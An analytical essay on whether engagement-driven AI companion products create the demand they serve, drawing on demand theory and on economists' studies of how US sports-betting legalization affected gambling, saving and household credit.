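# Do engagement-driven AI products create the demand they serve?

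## What it means for a product to create its own demand

An engagement-driven AI product is one that a company trains, designs or manages to raise how often, how long or how loyally people use it. Much of the public worry about such products concerns AI companions, which are chatbots that companies offer, or people use, as friends, partners or confidants. Suppose a companion app launches, and a year later a million people talk to it every day. The company could cite that number as proof that people badly needed someone to talk to, and a critic could cite it as proof that the company hooked them. The number is consistent with both claims because it doesn't show what those people would have done without the app.

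Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether products create the wants they satisfy. The best evidence so far comes from outside AI, and comparable work on chatbots has only begun. Researchers could compare behavior with and without a product when US states legalized online sports betting, and when experimenters paid people to spend less time on social media.

### Who uses AI companions

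"Engagement-driven" describes what a company does, while "companion" mostly describes what a user does, so a product can be one without the other. A study tool that a company tunes to bring students back every day is engagement-driven but not a companion. Many people also find a companion in software sold for office work. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyzes a survey of 467 British and American adults who use AI socially. Of these, 74.9 percent named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, and 19.7 percent named a dedicated app such as Replika. They spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with it, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours, which suggests that a minority of heavy users pulls the average up.

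In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai, policy researchers at the University of Toronto, argue that people return to companion apps and social media for different reasons. Social media users crave attention and news from other people, while companion apps keep users by making the software seem like a person. The researchers see the appeal of companion apps as more intimate.

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from 4 to 72 percent, depending on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted. The high figure comes from the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, which surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and counted anyone who had used an AI companion. Its definition covered any "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", including ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).

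*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27 percent of adult US internet users had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20 percent had turned to it when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat. Those who turned to it when lonely make up about 5 percent of adult internet users, close to the 4 percent of adults who told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they use chatbots for company. O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026) reports the Pew figure, along with a broader 10 percent who use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the broader figure is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

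Gallup's November 2026 survey covers the most countries, with about 16,000 respondents aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent of them had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. They also could not tell whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

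### Displaced, latent and created demand

The way to make sense of the million users is to sort them by what would have happened had the app never launched. Some would have used an older product, such as a rival chatbot, an online game or a forum. Their use is displaced demand, a term that covers the replacement of any older product, legal or illegal. Others already wanted someone to talk to at two in the morning and had nobody. They bring latent demand: a want that existed before the product and went unmet until it arrived. The rest would have felt no such want at all. They use the app only because exposure to it, its design or its marketing changed what they want, and this is created demand. With invented numbers, the million might divide like this:

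| Kind of demand | Without the app, these people would have | Daily users | Compulsive users among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | used an older product | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| Latent | gone on wanting something like it | 300,000 | 20,000 |
| Created | neither used nor wanted anything like it | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Of the app's million new users, 500,000 switched from similar products. The total number of people who use such products therefore rises by only 500,000, the latent and created users together. A company that reports a million new users overstates the market's growth by a factor of two, and a critic who blames the app for a million new habits makes the same mistake.

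Telling the 300,000 from the 200,000 is much harder. If the app never launched, neither group would do anything. They differ only in what they wanted beforehand, and people are unreliable at reporting that. In 1998 Steve Jobs told an interviewer that "people don't know what they want until you show it to them", as Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* recalls. His remark applies equally to a dormant want that Apple met and to a want that Apple created.

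Asking users how much they would miss the product helps a little. Of the companion users in the Elon University survey, 24 percent said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40 percent a bit and 36 percent not at all. The last group probably had no deep, long-standing need for a chatbot. The answers of the 24 percent are ambiguous, because people can miss something they always needed or something they have grown used to.

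AI companions also raise a problem that rarely comes up with betting, because the older "product" they replace may be a friend. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and then asked how their social lives had changed. In 7.7 percent of the answers, people mentioned going to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. These people already wanted help or company and could get it from other people, so their AI use was closer to displaced demand than to the other two kinds, even though no rival company lost a customer.

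Compulsive demand is use that people want to limit and fail to, or that continues despite harm they recognize. It has its own column in the table because it describes how a person uses a product, whereas the three-way split describes where the use came from. A man who could not stop playing an online game may move to the companion app and be unable to stop using that. His use is displaced and compulsive, and the app may have added nothing to his trouble. A widow with nobody to talk to may find company in the app and then be unable to put it down at night, so a latent want has turned into compulsive use. Most created demand in the example is harmless, since those 160,000 people picked up a new interest and are content with it.

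The definition resembles the one psychiatrists use for gambling. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) notes that the DSM-5, the standard US diagnostic manual, lists gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, characterized by persistent play despite harm and difficulty exercising control. The manual has no such entry for social media. Heavy use alone does not meet either definition. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and is glad of it has no compulsive demand. A light user can have some, for example if they try to stop after ten minutes every night and fail. Researchers have started to distinguish heavy use from compulsive demand when they survey AI users. The questionnaire for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a one-year follow-up of people from an earlier experiment, asked separately about frequency of use, dependence, liking and problematic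 use.

### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that people learn

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) gave the best-known version of the idea that production creates its own demand in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. A standard defense of economic growth holds that more goods are worth having because people urgently want them. Galbraith argued that this defense works only if the wants come from the people themselves. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a craving for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, finding him the goods is a kindness, however odd they are. But if he bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater effort, he might reasonably ask whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

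Galbraith thought rich societies were in the second position. In his account, production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbors have and come to want it, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, he wrote, is to create desires. In the book's fortieth-anniversary edition he put US advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, too much in his view for a theory of demand to ignore. He called this creation of wants the dependence effect, because the wants depend on the process that satisfies them. He concluded that if higher output also raises wants, economists can no longer assume that people are better off at the higher level of output.

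In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) argued that a want can be important even if a producer created it. He accepted that people probably have no inborn wants beyond food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest from others. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed. He had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and it seemed absurd to him to rank it lower for that reason. He argued that if wants mattered less because producers awakened them, literature, music and painting would be worth very little, and so would the work of every teacher who gets a pupil to like poetry.

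His second objection was to the word "create". Producers do try to shape what people want, he wrote, but each is only one influence among many, including rival producers and the example of other consumers, and none can determine what a particular person will want. He added that if one could, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

Hayek's logic seems right. A want isn't bad just because a product created it, which is why "created demand" is a neutral term. But his concession leaves open the factual question of how much one producer can steer one person. An advertiser in 1961 addressed millions at once and learned slowly what worked, whereas a chatbot answers each user individually and its maker can adjust it based on how users respond. This brings the chatbot closer to the case Hayek set aside. Competition still supports his position, since 47 percent of companion users in the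 Elon University survey regularly used two or more chatbots, so many of them could stop using any one.

Hayek's defense is weakest for compulsive demand. A reader who learned to love Austen is glad she did, but someone who keeps trying and failing to cut down already disapproves of her own want. We can see the problem without a theory of where the want came from.

### Habit, present bias, and wanting without liking

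How could use change what a person wants later? Economists' standard answer treats past use as a stock that builds up and wears off. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the model its best-known form. Written in daily steps, and without a term for money spent on speeding or slowing the decay, their equation for the stock is

S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + c(t)

Here S(t) is the stock of past use on day t, c(t) is use on that day, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each day. If δ is 0.1 and a woman chats for one hour a day, her stock levels off at 10 hours, where each day's new hour replaces the hour that fades. If she stops, less than half the stock remains after a week.

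The stock matters because it feeds back into use. Near a steady level, use in Becker and Murphy's model follows a straight line:

c(t) = a + b × S(t)

The number b is the extra use that each unit of stock brings, and a covers everything else that affects use, such as price and taste. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted when using more now leads her to use more later, which here means that b is above zero. If b is smaller than δ, use settles at a steady level. If b is larger than δ, each rise in the stock generates more new use than fading removes, and there is a tipping point. People who start below it drift back to zero, and people who start above it keep using more. For strongly addictive goods, Becker and Murphy expected to see two clusters of people, one near abstention and one at high use, with few steady light users between them. They gave cigarettes and cocaine as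 examples.

A product can create demand when past use raises later use. A free month on a companion app raises current use (c) for thirty days. This adds to the stock of past use (S), which continues to raise use after the offer ends. Some of that later use would never have occurred without the free month. It need not be compulsive, since Becker and Murphy's consumers foresee the consequences and choose them anyway, and Allcott and his coauthors point out that habit can reflect learning that benefits the user.

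Compulsive demand needs something more, and the usual candidate is present bias, the tendency to give whatever is happening now extra weight. The simplest formula is

U = u(0) + β × [u(1) + u(2) + …]

U is how good an option looks at the moment of choosing. The term u(0) is the enjoyment it brings at once, u(1) and u(2) are the enjoyment or discomfort one and two days later, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on everything that comes later. Suppose another half hour with a chatbot at midnight is worth 10 at once and −15 the next day, when the user is tired, and her β is 0.6. The morning before, with both the pleasure and the tiredness still to come, the half hour scores 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, so she plans to stop. At midnight it scores 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so she stays on. With β at 1 she would reject it both times. Present-biased people thus use more than they planned to, and researchers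 can measure the gap between plan and action.

Product design can widen the gap. *Just One More Clip*, a model of short-video apps, assumes that while a user watches one clip, temptation moves on to the next. If each clip ends before the temptation fades, the user always has to decide whether to stop while still strongly tempted. A chat in which each reply invites another message has a similar structure, but the model was built for video, so the comparison is only suggestive.

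Allcott and his coauthors explain that habit and present bias also reinforce each other, because weak self-control raises use today and today's use raises use tomorrow. They separated the two in an experiment on social media. Part of their evidence for present bias was that people would pay for a tool that blocked their own apps, which a planner like Becker and Murphy's would have no reason to do.

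Psychologists make a related distinction between wanting, the pull to use something, and liking, the enjoyment it gives. The two usually go together, but not when someone opens an app for the tenth time in an hour and gets almost no enjoyment from it. Becker and Murphy describe a similar pattern in harmful addictions, where studies usually find both reinforcement (using more now raises later use) and tolerance (the same amount satisfies less after heavy past use). So a falling b would show up in behavior but falling enjoyment would not, and usage data alone can show wanting rise without showing that liking has declined. Surveys mostly measure liking. In the Elon University survey, 77 percent of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 16 percent said they feel worse. High liking is reassuring about the average user but does not rule out compulsive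 use, since the woman at midnight also enjoyed her half hour.

### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe the same million people with and without the app, so researchers look for a comparison group. Difference-in-differences is the method they use most when a product reaches some places before others. It compares the change in places that got the product with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose the companion app launches in one state and not in its neighbor, and researchers record the average minutes a day that residents spend on all products of this kind:

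| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the app | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| State without it | 25 | 29 | +4 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the app's estimated effect is 12 minutes. But use also rose by 4 minutes in the neighboring state, which did not have the app, so the adjusted estimate is 12 − 4 = 8 minutes. This assumes that use in the first state would also have risen by 4 minutes without the launch. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether use in the two states changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

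The table counts time on every product of this kind, so time that moved from an older app cancels out. The 8 minutes therefore combine latent and created demand. Counting only minutes on the new app would have wrongly treated displaced use as new use.

US states legalized sports betting on different dates, which suits the method. A chatbot usually launches everywhere on the same day, leaving no state to compare with, so researchers studying AI more often create the two groups by random assignment. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Their main estimate uses the same subtraction, the change from baseline in one group minus the change in the other. Random assignment makes it much easier to believe that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

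The 8 minutes are an average over all residents, including those who never opened the app. This is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of access on everyone who gets it. Take-up is the share of people who start using a product because it became available. If take-up in the first state is 10 percent, and the launch changed nothing for anyone else, the effect averages 80 minutes a day among those who took up the app. In the social media experiment by Allcott and his coauthors, 89 percent of the people who received a tool for limiting their screen time used it, so the average effect over everyone was close to the average over users. The two can differ greatly for gambling or companion apps, which most adults never start using. A small effect on a state's average debt or loneliness may therefore be a large one for the few who took up the product.

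Dividing the average change in loneliness across a state by the share of residents who took up the app gives the effect on users only if the app doesn't affect non-users. That is doubtful for companion apps. A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot may leave a friend with nobody to call, and the friend's loneliness counts in the state average even though he never installed the app.

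## Legal sports betting: how much of the betting was new

Until 2018, federal law kept sports betting illegal almost everywhere in the United States. By the middle of 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia had legalized it in some form. They did so on dates spread over eight years, so betting was legal in some states while it was still illegal in neighboring ones. Economists have used those dates to estimate how much of the betting would have happened without legalization.

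### One ruling and many start dates

In 1992 Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, a federal ban on sports betting that exempted only Nevada and limited schemes in three other states, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet*. New Jersey's voters chose to legalize sports betting in 2011. The state lost its first court case, rewrote its law and tried again, and in May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban in *Murphy v. NCAA*. The ruling let each state decide whether to legalize sports betting. Delaware took in-person bets from June 2018, and New Jersey opened online betting two months later. Missouri, the latest state to open according to the Tax Foundation, did so in December 2025.

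According to Maggiulli (2026), in *The Gamble of Your Life*, Americans legally bet $6.6 billion on sports in 2018 and $165 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the share of this money that sportsbooks (the companies that take the bets) kept rose from 6.7 to 10.1 percent, so their revenue grew nearly forty times, from about $0.44 billion to $16.7 billion. Like the companion app's million users, these totals mix new demand with old, including bets that people used to place with illegal bookmakers.

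Comparing states works better, provided that states did not legalize just as their residents were becoming more interested in betting anyway. The dates look fairly arbitrary in this respect. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) attributes the exact timing mostly to legislative and court calendars, and finds that a state's economic growth did not predict when it would legalize. Comparing states also removes much of the effect of national shocks such as the pandemic, which hit every state in the same quarters.

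However, some people in the comparison states had access to legal betting too. Betting apps check the phone's location rather than the owner's home address, so someone who lives in a state without legal betting can drive over the border and place a bet.

### Betting on both sides of the border

Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, designed their analysis around this problem. They used anonymized records from more than 80 million bank and card accounts to total households' online deposits to 13 large sportsbooks in 1,690 counties, for every quarter from the start of 2018 to the autumn of 2025. Total deposits are smaller than total bets, because a person who deposits $100, wins and bets the winnings again adds only the original $100 to the data.

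A county in their model can have access to betting in two ways. Leaving out the details, the equation is

betting(i,t) = county(i) + quarter(t) + τD × D(i,t) + τS × S(i,t) + error

Here i is the county and t is the quarter. The terms county(i) and quarter(t) absorb permanent differences between counties and shocks that affect all counties at once. D equals 1 once the county's own state has legalized. S equals 1 while a nearby state has legalized and the county's own state has not. For example, when Kansas legalized, S switched to 1 on the Missouri side of Kansas City, while D stayed at 0 because Missouri had not legalized. A model without S would have included the Missouri counties in the comparison group, and their cross-border betting would have made the effect in Kansas look too small. Goss and Mangrum let both effects vary with time since legalization and then averaged them. They also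 assumed that a neighbor's law stops mattering once a county's own state legalizes, which seems safe because residents can then bet from home.

Their estimates, per quarter, are:

| | Before | Effect of legalization in own state | Effect of a legal state within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that deposit | 0.63% | +3.09 points | +0.44 points |
| Deposits per household, including those that don't bet | $2.50 | +$45.95 | +$6.68 |
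| Deposits per betting household | $314 | +$600 | +$308 |
| Total deposits in the county | | × 10.6 | × 2.3 |

The tenfold rise comes from a model in logarithms, where a coefficient of 2.36 means a factor of e^2.36, or about 10.6. Near a border, total deposits rose by 132 percent, roughly 14 percent of the direct effect. The border effect shrank steadily as Goss and Mangrum drew wider circles around the legal states, and it was close to zero at 60 miles, as one would expect if people were driving across the border to bet.

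Take-up of 3.1 percentage points is lower than some other figures, but they measure different things. Goss and Mangrum count only households that deposit money in a given quarter, while Baker and his coauthors estimate a 13.9 percent chance that a household in a legalizing state ever bets. Maggiulli cites a survey in which 52 percent of men aged 18 to 49 had an online sportsbook account, but many people open an account, perhaps for the sign-up bonus, and never use it again.

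Their descriptive figures also allow a rough check by hand, using the same subtraction as in the companion-app example. The share of households that made a sportsbook deposit changed like this:

| | Early 2018 | Early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that legalized | 0.433% | 5.63% | +5.197 |
| States that did not | 0.290% | 1.28% | +0.990 |

The raw difference-in-differences is 5.197 − 0.990, or about 4.2 percentage points, roughly a third more than the published 3.09. Timing probably explains most of the gap. The published figure averages over about the first three years of legal betting, while the raw one compares 2018 with 2025, when some states had had legal betting for more than six years and participation was still rising slowly. The raw figure also includes the states that legalized before 2020, which Goss and Mangrum leave out of their average because the industry was still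 small then. It compares two football playoff seasons, when betting peaks, whereas the published estimate covers the whole year, and it gives populous counties more weight.

Subtracting the whole 0.990-point rise in the other states, however, takes away too much, because part of it came from people who drove to a state where betting was legal. When Goss and Mangrum ignored border traffic in their own model, their estimate dropped from 3.09 to 2.92 points.

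Prediction markets are a newer problem for comparisons between states, and may be harder to correct for. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* (2026) reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, much of it on sports, grew from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026. If people in states without legal sportsbooks can bet on games there, researchers can no longer use those states to see what happens without the product. Goss and Mangrum's data end before most of that growth, but later studies will have to account for it.

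### What bettors gave up

Legalization clearly raised legal betting, but whether it raised gambling as a whole depends on how much of that betting replaced other gambling. Baker and colleagues used transaction data through September 2023 to track income, card spending, brokerage transfers and betting deposits for each of 230,171 households.

In the data, legalization raised deposits by an average of about $25 per household per quarter. The increase started much lower and leveled off near $60 after three years. About 70 percent of bettors came back to deposit at least two more times, and nearly 40 percent did so more than ten times. After twelve quarters, bettors deposited around eight times as much per quarter as they had at the start. The top third of bettors deposited an average of $299 a quarter, and the bottom third $1.39.

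This pattern fits Becker and Murphy's model when past use raises later use, but habit is only one explanation. Baker and his coauthors list addiction alongside marketing, growing social acceptance, and learning from friends. Sportsbooks also give out many free bets when they enter a state, so new customers need to deposit little of their own money at first. Some of the later growth in deposits may come from those free bets running out.

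The households did not seem to fund their sports betting by gambling less elsewhere. Online poker stayed flat and lottery play went up slightly, especially among households that often overdrew their accounts. Total household spending didn't change, but more of it went to restaurants, cable television and entertainment. Households invested less. Net transfers to brokerage accounts dropped by about 14 percent, a loss of $0.99 for every dollar deposited with a sportsbook, according to the 2024 working paper.

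Baker and his coauthors estimated the dollar figure using the fact that men bet more than women. They could not see anyone's sex, so they picked households that shopped heavily at stores with mostly male customers. After legalization, those households bet more and invested $41 less each quarter than other households in the same state. Dividing the gap in investment by the gap in betting gives $0.99 less invested per extra dollar bet. The method works only if these households had no other reason to change how they invested just when their state legalized betting.

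The figure has not held up well. In August 2024, Route Fifty's *Sports betting is soaking 'financially constrained' households* reported an earlier estimate of roughly $2. The final paper, which covered 184,000 households, came out in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026. *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*, a summary from BYU, the university of two of the researchers, gives a 20 percent drop in net investment and a loss of roughly 20 cents per dollar among the heaviest bettors. People invested less in every version, but the popular claim that each dollar bet is a dollar not invested goes well beyond the final result.

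A drop in investment doesn't by itself show that betting met a demand people already had. A household that bets money it would have put in an index fund has started gambling instead of saving. The exception is investing for the thrill, which betting can replace. Net deposits to Robinhood, a brokerage popular with young traders, fell by more than 30 percent of their average, and households with low savings put much less into cryptocurrency. In dollars, however, these declines were small compared with the decline at traditional brokerages.

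### Lottery tickets that the bank data miss

Incomplete data weaken the finding that other gambling did not fall. Baker and his coauthors acknowledge that bank records identify only a small part of lottery spending. The records do not identify a ticket that someone buys with cash or along with groceries.

*Gambling with State Budgets* (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues, 2026) uses state accounts, which include every lottery ticket sold, to study net lottery revenue in 42 states from 2012 to 2023. It compares states before and after sports betting began with states that had not yet started. Lottery revenue fell by about 13 percent, or 10 percent after adjusting for the size of the adult population. Revenue changed little in the first years, and then the decline grew. The result held when any single state was dropped from the sample. The longest-run estimate is less certain, because only New Jersey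 had five years of legal betting by the end of the data.

Other researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. Nedved, Nason and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Betting, Lotteries, and State Revenues in the Post-PASPA Era*, found no significant change in monthly lottery sales in 18 states. In research summarized by New York University's Stern School of Business, lottery sales rose 17.3 percent where states launched only online betting. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and two coauthors found a decline of about 5 percent over the first 16 months, according to the Foster School of Business' *Online Sports Gambling Isn’t the Tax Windfall States Expected*. They also compared convenience stores a few miles apart on the border between Oregon, which had legal online betting, and Washington, which did not. Lottery sales fell only in the Oregon stores, and the decline came mainly from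 the heaviest lottery buyers.

The delay that Coombs and his coauthors found could explain some of the disagreement, since a study of only the first year or two would find little effect. Gaps in bank records also help explain the conflict with Baker. If someone who buys lottery tickets with cash every week cuts back sharply, bank records won't show it, but they will show an increase when a sports fan starts buying tickets by card. Both results can be correct for the purchases they cover, but the state accounts are better evidence for lottery play as a whole.

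Baker and his coauthors found that bettors were about four times as likely as other households to have bought lottery tickets. Because so many of the new bettors already gambled, sports betting could have replaced other gambling on a large scale. It could equally be that people who like gambling wanted more of it.

### How much of sportsbook revenue the lottery lost

Lotteries and sports betting are best compared by what players lose, because money wagered means something different in each. According to figures from Coombs and colleagues, players lose an average of $35 on $100 of lottery tickets but less than $9 on $100 of sports bets, where they often bet the rest again.

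State lotteries made $29.7 billion in fiscal 2024 after prizes and running costs. About $30 of every $35 that players lose goes to the state, so players nationwide lost around 29.7 × 35/30 = $34.7 billion. Some of this came from California, Texas and other states without legal sports betting. This estimate assumes that three-quarters of it, $26 billion, came from states that had legalized sports betting, and the result scales with that fraction. If sports betting reduced lottery losses in those states by 10 percent, players there would otherwise have lost 26/0.9 = $28.9 billion, or $2.9 billion more.

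Sportsbooks kept $13.7 billion in 2024, according to a study that Edelstein (2025), in *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative*, describes. Dividing $2.9 billion by $13.7 billion gives 21 percent. The other lottery estimates give:

| Source of the estimate | Fall in lottery revenue | Reduced lottery losses | Share of sportsbook revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedved and colleagues | none | $0 | 0% |
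| Foster School of Business | 5% | $1.4 billion | 10% |
| Coombs and colleagues, adjusted for population | 10% | $2.9 billion | 21% |
| Coombs and colleagues, unadjusted | 13% | $3.9 billion | 28% |

Statistical uncertainty in the 10 percent estimate alone means the share could be from about 3 to 39 percent. If the effect continued to grow after 2023, the share is higher than the table shows. Still, even the larger estimates leave most of sportsbooks' earnings unexplained.

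Other legal gambling could account for more of it. Coombs and his coauthors cite one study that found losses at video lottery terminals, which are similar to slot machines, and another that found no short-run losses at Pennsylvania's casinos. The strongest case for large displacement comes from Michael Mandel, the economist behind the study that Edelstein describes. Gambling made up 1.07 percent of US consumer spending in 2017 and 1.04 percent in 2024, even though legal sports betting had boomed in between. Mandel concludes that sports betting mostly moved gambling dollars around. But a national before-and-after comparison can't rule out that spending at casinos and on lotteries was falling for other reasons and that new sports betting made up the difference. The introduction of state lotteries is a precedent for new gambling money. Households paid for the tickets mainly by cutting spending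 on things other than gambling, according to research by the economist Melissa Kearney that the advocacy group Stop Predatory Gambling summarizes.

### Did legal apps replace illegal bookmakers?

The industry says most of the betting existed before legalization. "It's not that people started betting when the court invalidated PASPA [the 1992 act]," an executive of the American Gaming Association told Front Office Sports (2023). He said more Americans simply had access to legal sportsbooks. The FSGA, a fantasy-sports trade group, argued in *Lotteries and Sports Betting* (2022) that legal sportsbooks earned most of their revenue from former black-market customers, and that this was why lottery revenue had held up. More recent lottery evidence counts against that argument.

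None of the transaction data can test the claim directly. Goss and Mangrum count deposits to legal US sportsbooks, which leaves out cash bets with bookmakers and money on offshore sites. The tenfold rise they found is in legal betting, and it would look the same if every new customer had come from a bookmaker. Supporters of legalization have no better numbers. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, concedes in *Legalizing sports betting is the right call* that it is hard to know what was happening in the illegal market.

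Surveys provide some support for the industry's argument, because people can report a bet wherever they placed it. In the figures that Mandel cites, 3.7 percent of adults bet weekly in 2018, when few states had legalized, compared with 6.2 percent in 2021 and 5.0 percent in 2024. If these answers include bets with bookmakers and friends, weekly betting was already about three-quarters as common in 2018 as in 2024, which is a reasonable argument that many regular bettors were not new. But these percentages don't measure how much people bet. Someone who used to bet $10 a week with a colleague may now bet $100 a week on an app.

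Indirect evidence rules out the idea that legal betting merely replaced illegal betting. If people had only moved the same bets from a bookmaker to an app, the rest of their budgets should not have changed. Instead, investment fell, and so did lottery sales in most of the studies that found any change. Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, found that fewer households had enough to eat during football seasons after legalization, and Goss and Mangrum found more people behind on their debts. Legal betting could still have replaced a lot of illegal betting, since people who switched from a bookmaker to an app could have done themselves new harm by betting more. The share of today's legal betting that replaced illegal bets might be a tenth or a half, and nobody has a good way to tell which is closer.

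### Which part was latent and which part was created

The betting left after subtracting the lottery money and the illegal money is a mixture of latent and created demand. Legal access arrived on a single day in each state, while betting grew over years, and this difference in timing is the best clue to the mixture. Goss and Mangrum estimate that deposits per household rose by about $20 in the first quarter and by a total of about $40 after three years. Deposits from people who had long wanted to bet, or who already had a bookmaker, should fall mostly in the first $20. The second $20 came after the law had stopped changing, so it is the best candidate for created demand. Participation rose much less over the same period, so most of the later growth came from larger deposits per betting household.

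The timing of bets separates existing demand from new demand only roughly. Advertising and free bets on launch day can create demand immediately, and someone who had long wanted to bet but hadn't may take two years to download the app.

Deposits from before the pandemic also suggest that access alone was not enough. Several states already had legal online betting in 2019, yet the average bettor in legal states deposited less than $500 a quarter. By mid-2021 the figure had passed $1,000. Goss and Mangrum connect the low early deposits to the sportsbooks, many of which had not yet paid for their apps and large advertising campaigns. If they are right, much of the demand depended on what the companies did once betting was legal. But deposits rose during a period that also brought lockdowns, stimulus checks and free evenings, and because these affected the whole country, no comparison group can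 separate out their effects.

The border counties provide some evidence of latent demand, because people who drive to another state to bet on their phones must want to bet quite badly. These travelers raised participation by 0.44 points, about a seventh of the effect of full legalization. Some of this demand may still be new, since television advertising and enthusiastic friends can also reach people across state lines.

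McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur (2024) studied the same launches with household financial data in *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk*. An earlier version, *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling*, found that new gamblers drove the first spike in irresponsible gambling, but that people who had gambled before legalization accounted for more of the lasting increase, although they made up only 17.3 percent of the panel. Their earlier gambling shows that they already had a taste for it, but not whether they had always wanted to gamble this much.

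Legalization also brought access, advertising, bonuses and apps built for repeat betting all at once, so a comparison between states measures their combined effect. It cannot show how much betting would remain if a state kept the access and banned the bonuses. Deposits also don't show whether demand is compulsive, because a bank statement doesn't record whether someone has tried to stop.

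## Legal sports betting: debt, diagnoses and mental health

If some of the new betting is compulsive, there should be signs of it beyond deposits, such as unpaid loans, calls to gambling helplines and visits to doctors. Researchers have looked for all of these in the states that legalized sports betting. They know most about debt, but it is the least direct sign, since people can also lose money on bets they were happy to make.

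### Two very different estimates for credit scores

*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used the credit reports of about 7 million Americans to compare states that legalized sports betting with states that had not yet done so or never did. Lenders use credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, to predict whether someone will repay. In the working paper, scores fell by an average of roughly 0.3 percent, or about 2 points. In the later version, accepted by *Management Science*, they fell by only 0.7 points after a state allowed any sports betting, but by about 12 points when a state that already had in-person betting added online betting. Both versions also report more bankruptcies, more debt in collections and more missed car payments.

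Goss and Mangrum, who measured betting on both sides of state borders, also examined the New York Fed's 5 percent sample of credit reports. After online betting became legal, a county's median credit score fell by 0.90 points, which could be chance. When they repeated the analysis by ZIP code, which gave them more data, the fall was 1.07 points and barely statistically significant. The share of people at least 90 days behind on some debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from a base of 10.71 percent. This delinquency rate began to climb about a year after legalization and was up by half a percentage point after three years. Credit scores hardly moved for the first two years. Unlike Hollenbeck and his coauthors, Goss and Mangrum found no rise in bankruptcies.

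The estimates of 12 points and 1 point differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. The 0.7-point estimate is for any legal betting compared with none, while the 12-point estimate is for online plus in-person betting compared with in-person betting alone. Goss and Mangrum date legalization from the first legal online bet, so their question is closer to the one behind the 12-point estimate, yet their answer is close to 0.7 points.

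Hollenbeck and his coauthors also use a different average, studying mean scores where Goss and Mangrum study medians. If 3 percent of people each lost 100 points, the mean would fall by 3 points and the median would barely move. Goss and Mangrum's New York Fed figure therefore probably misses some of the damage to the people hit worst. But for this to explain an 11-point gap, 11 percent of all adults would have to lose 100 points each.

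The 12-point fall in credit scores under online betting is also hard to reconcile with the 0.7-point fall under any legal betting in the same paper. In the 2024 working paper, the period of "any legal betting" starts with the first legal bet and continues after online betting arrives. If the later version defines it the same way, and half of its data after legalization come from places with online betting, the 12-point fall alone should lower the overall average by 6 points. For the overall fall to be only 0.7 points, in-person betting would have to raise credit scores by about 5 points, which is hard to believe.

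A likelier explanation is that the larger estimate is based on limited data. Most states that introduced in-person betting added online betting soon afterwards, with Arkansas and New York as the main exceptions. Researchers therefore had little time to observe in-person betting on its own, and debts can take a year or more to go bad. The states that allowed only in-person betting are few and mostly small, such as Delaware, Montana and South Dakota, so they are a weak comparison group.

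The number of bettors also suggests that a 12-point fall is too large. Baker and his coauthors estimate that 13.9 percent of households ever bet. If those households accounted for the whole fall, they would have lost an average of 12/0.139, or about 86 points, each. That would be a severe loss even for someone who had missed months of payments. A fall of about one point is the better estimate for an average state.

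### Did the pandemic distort the results?

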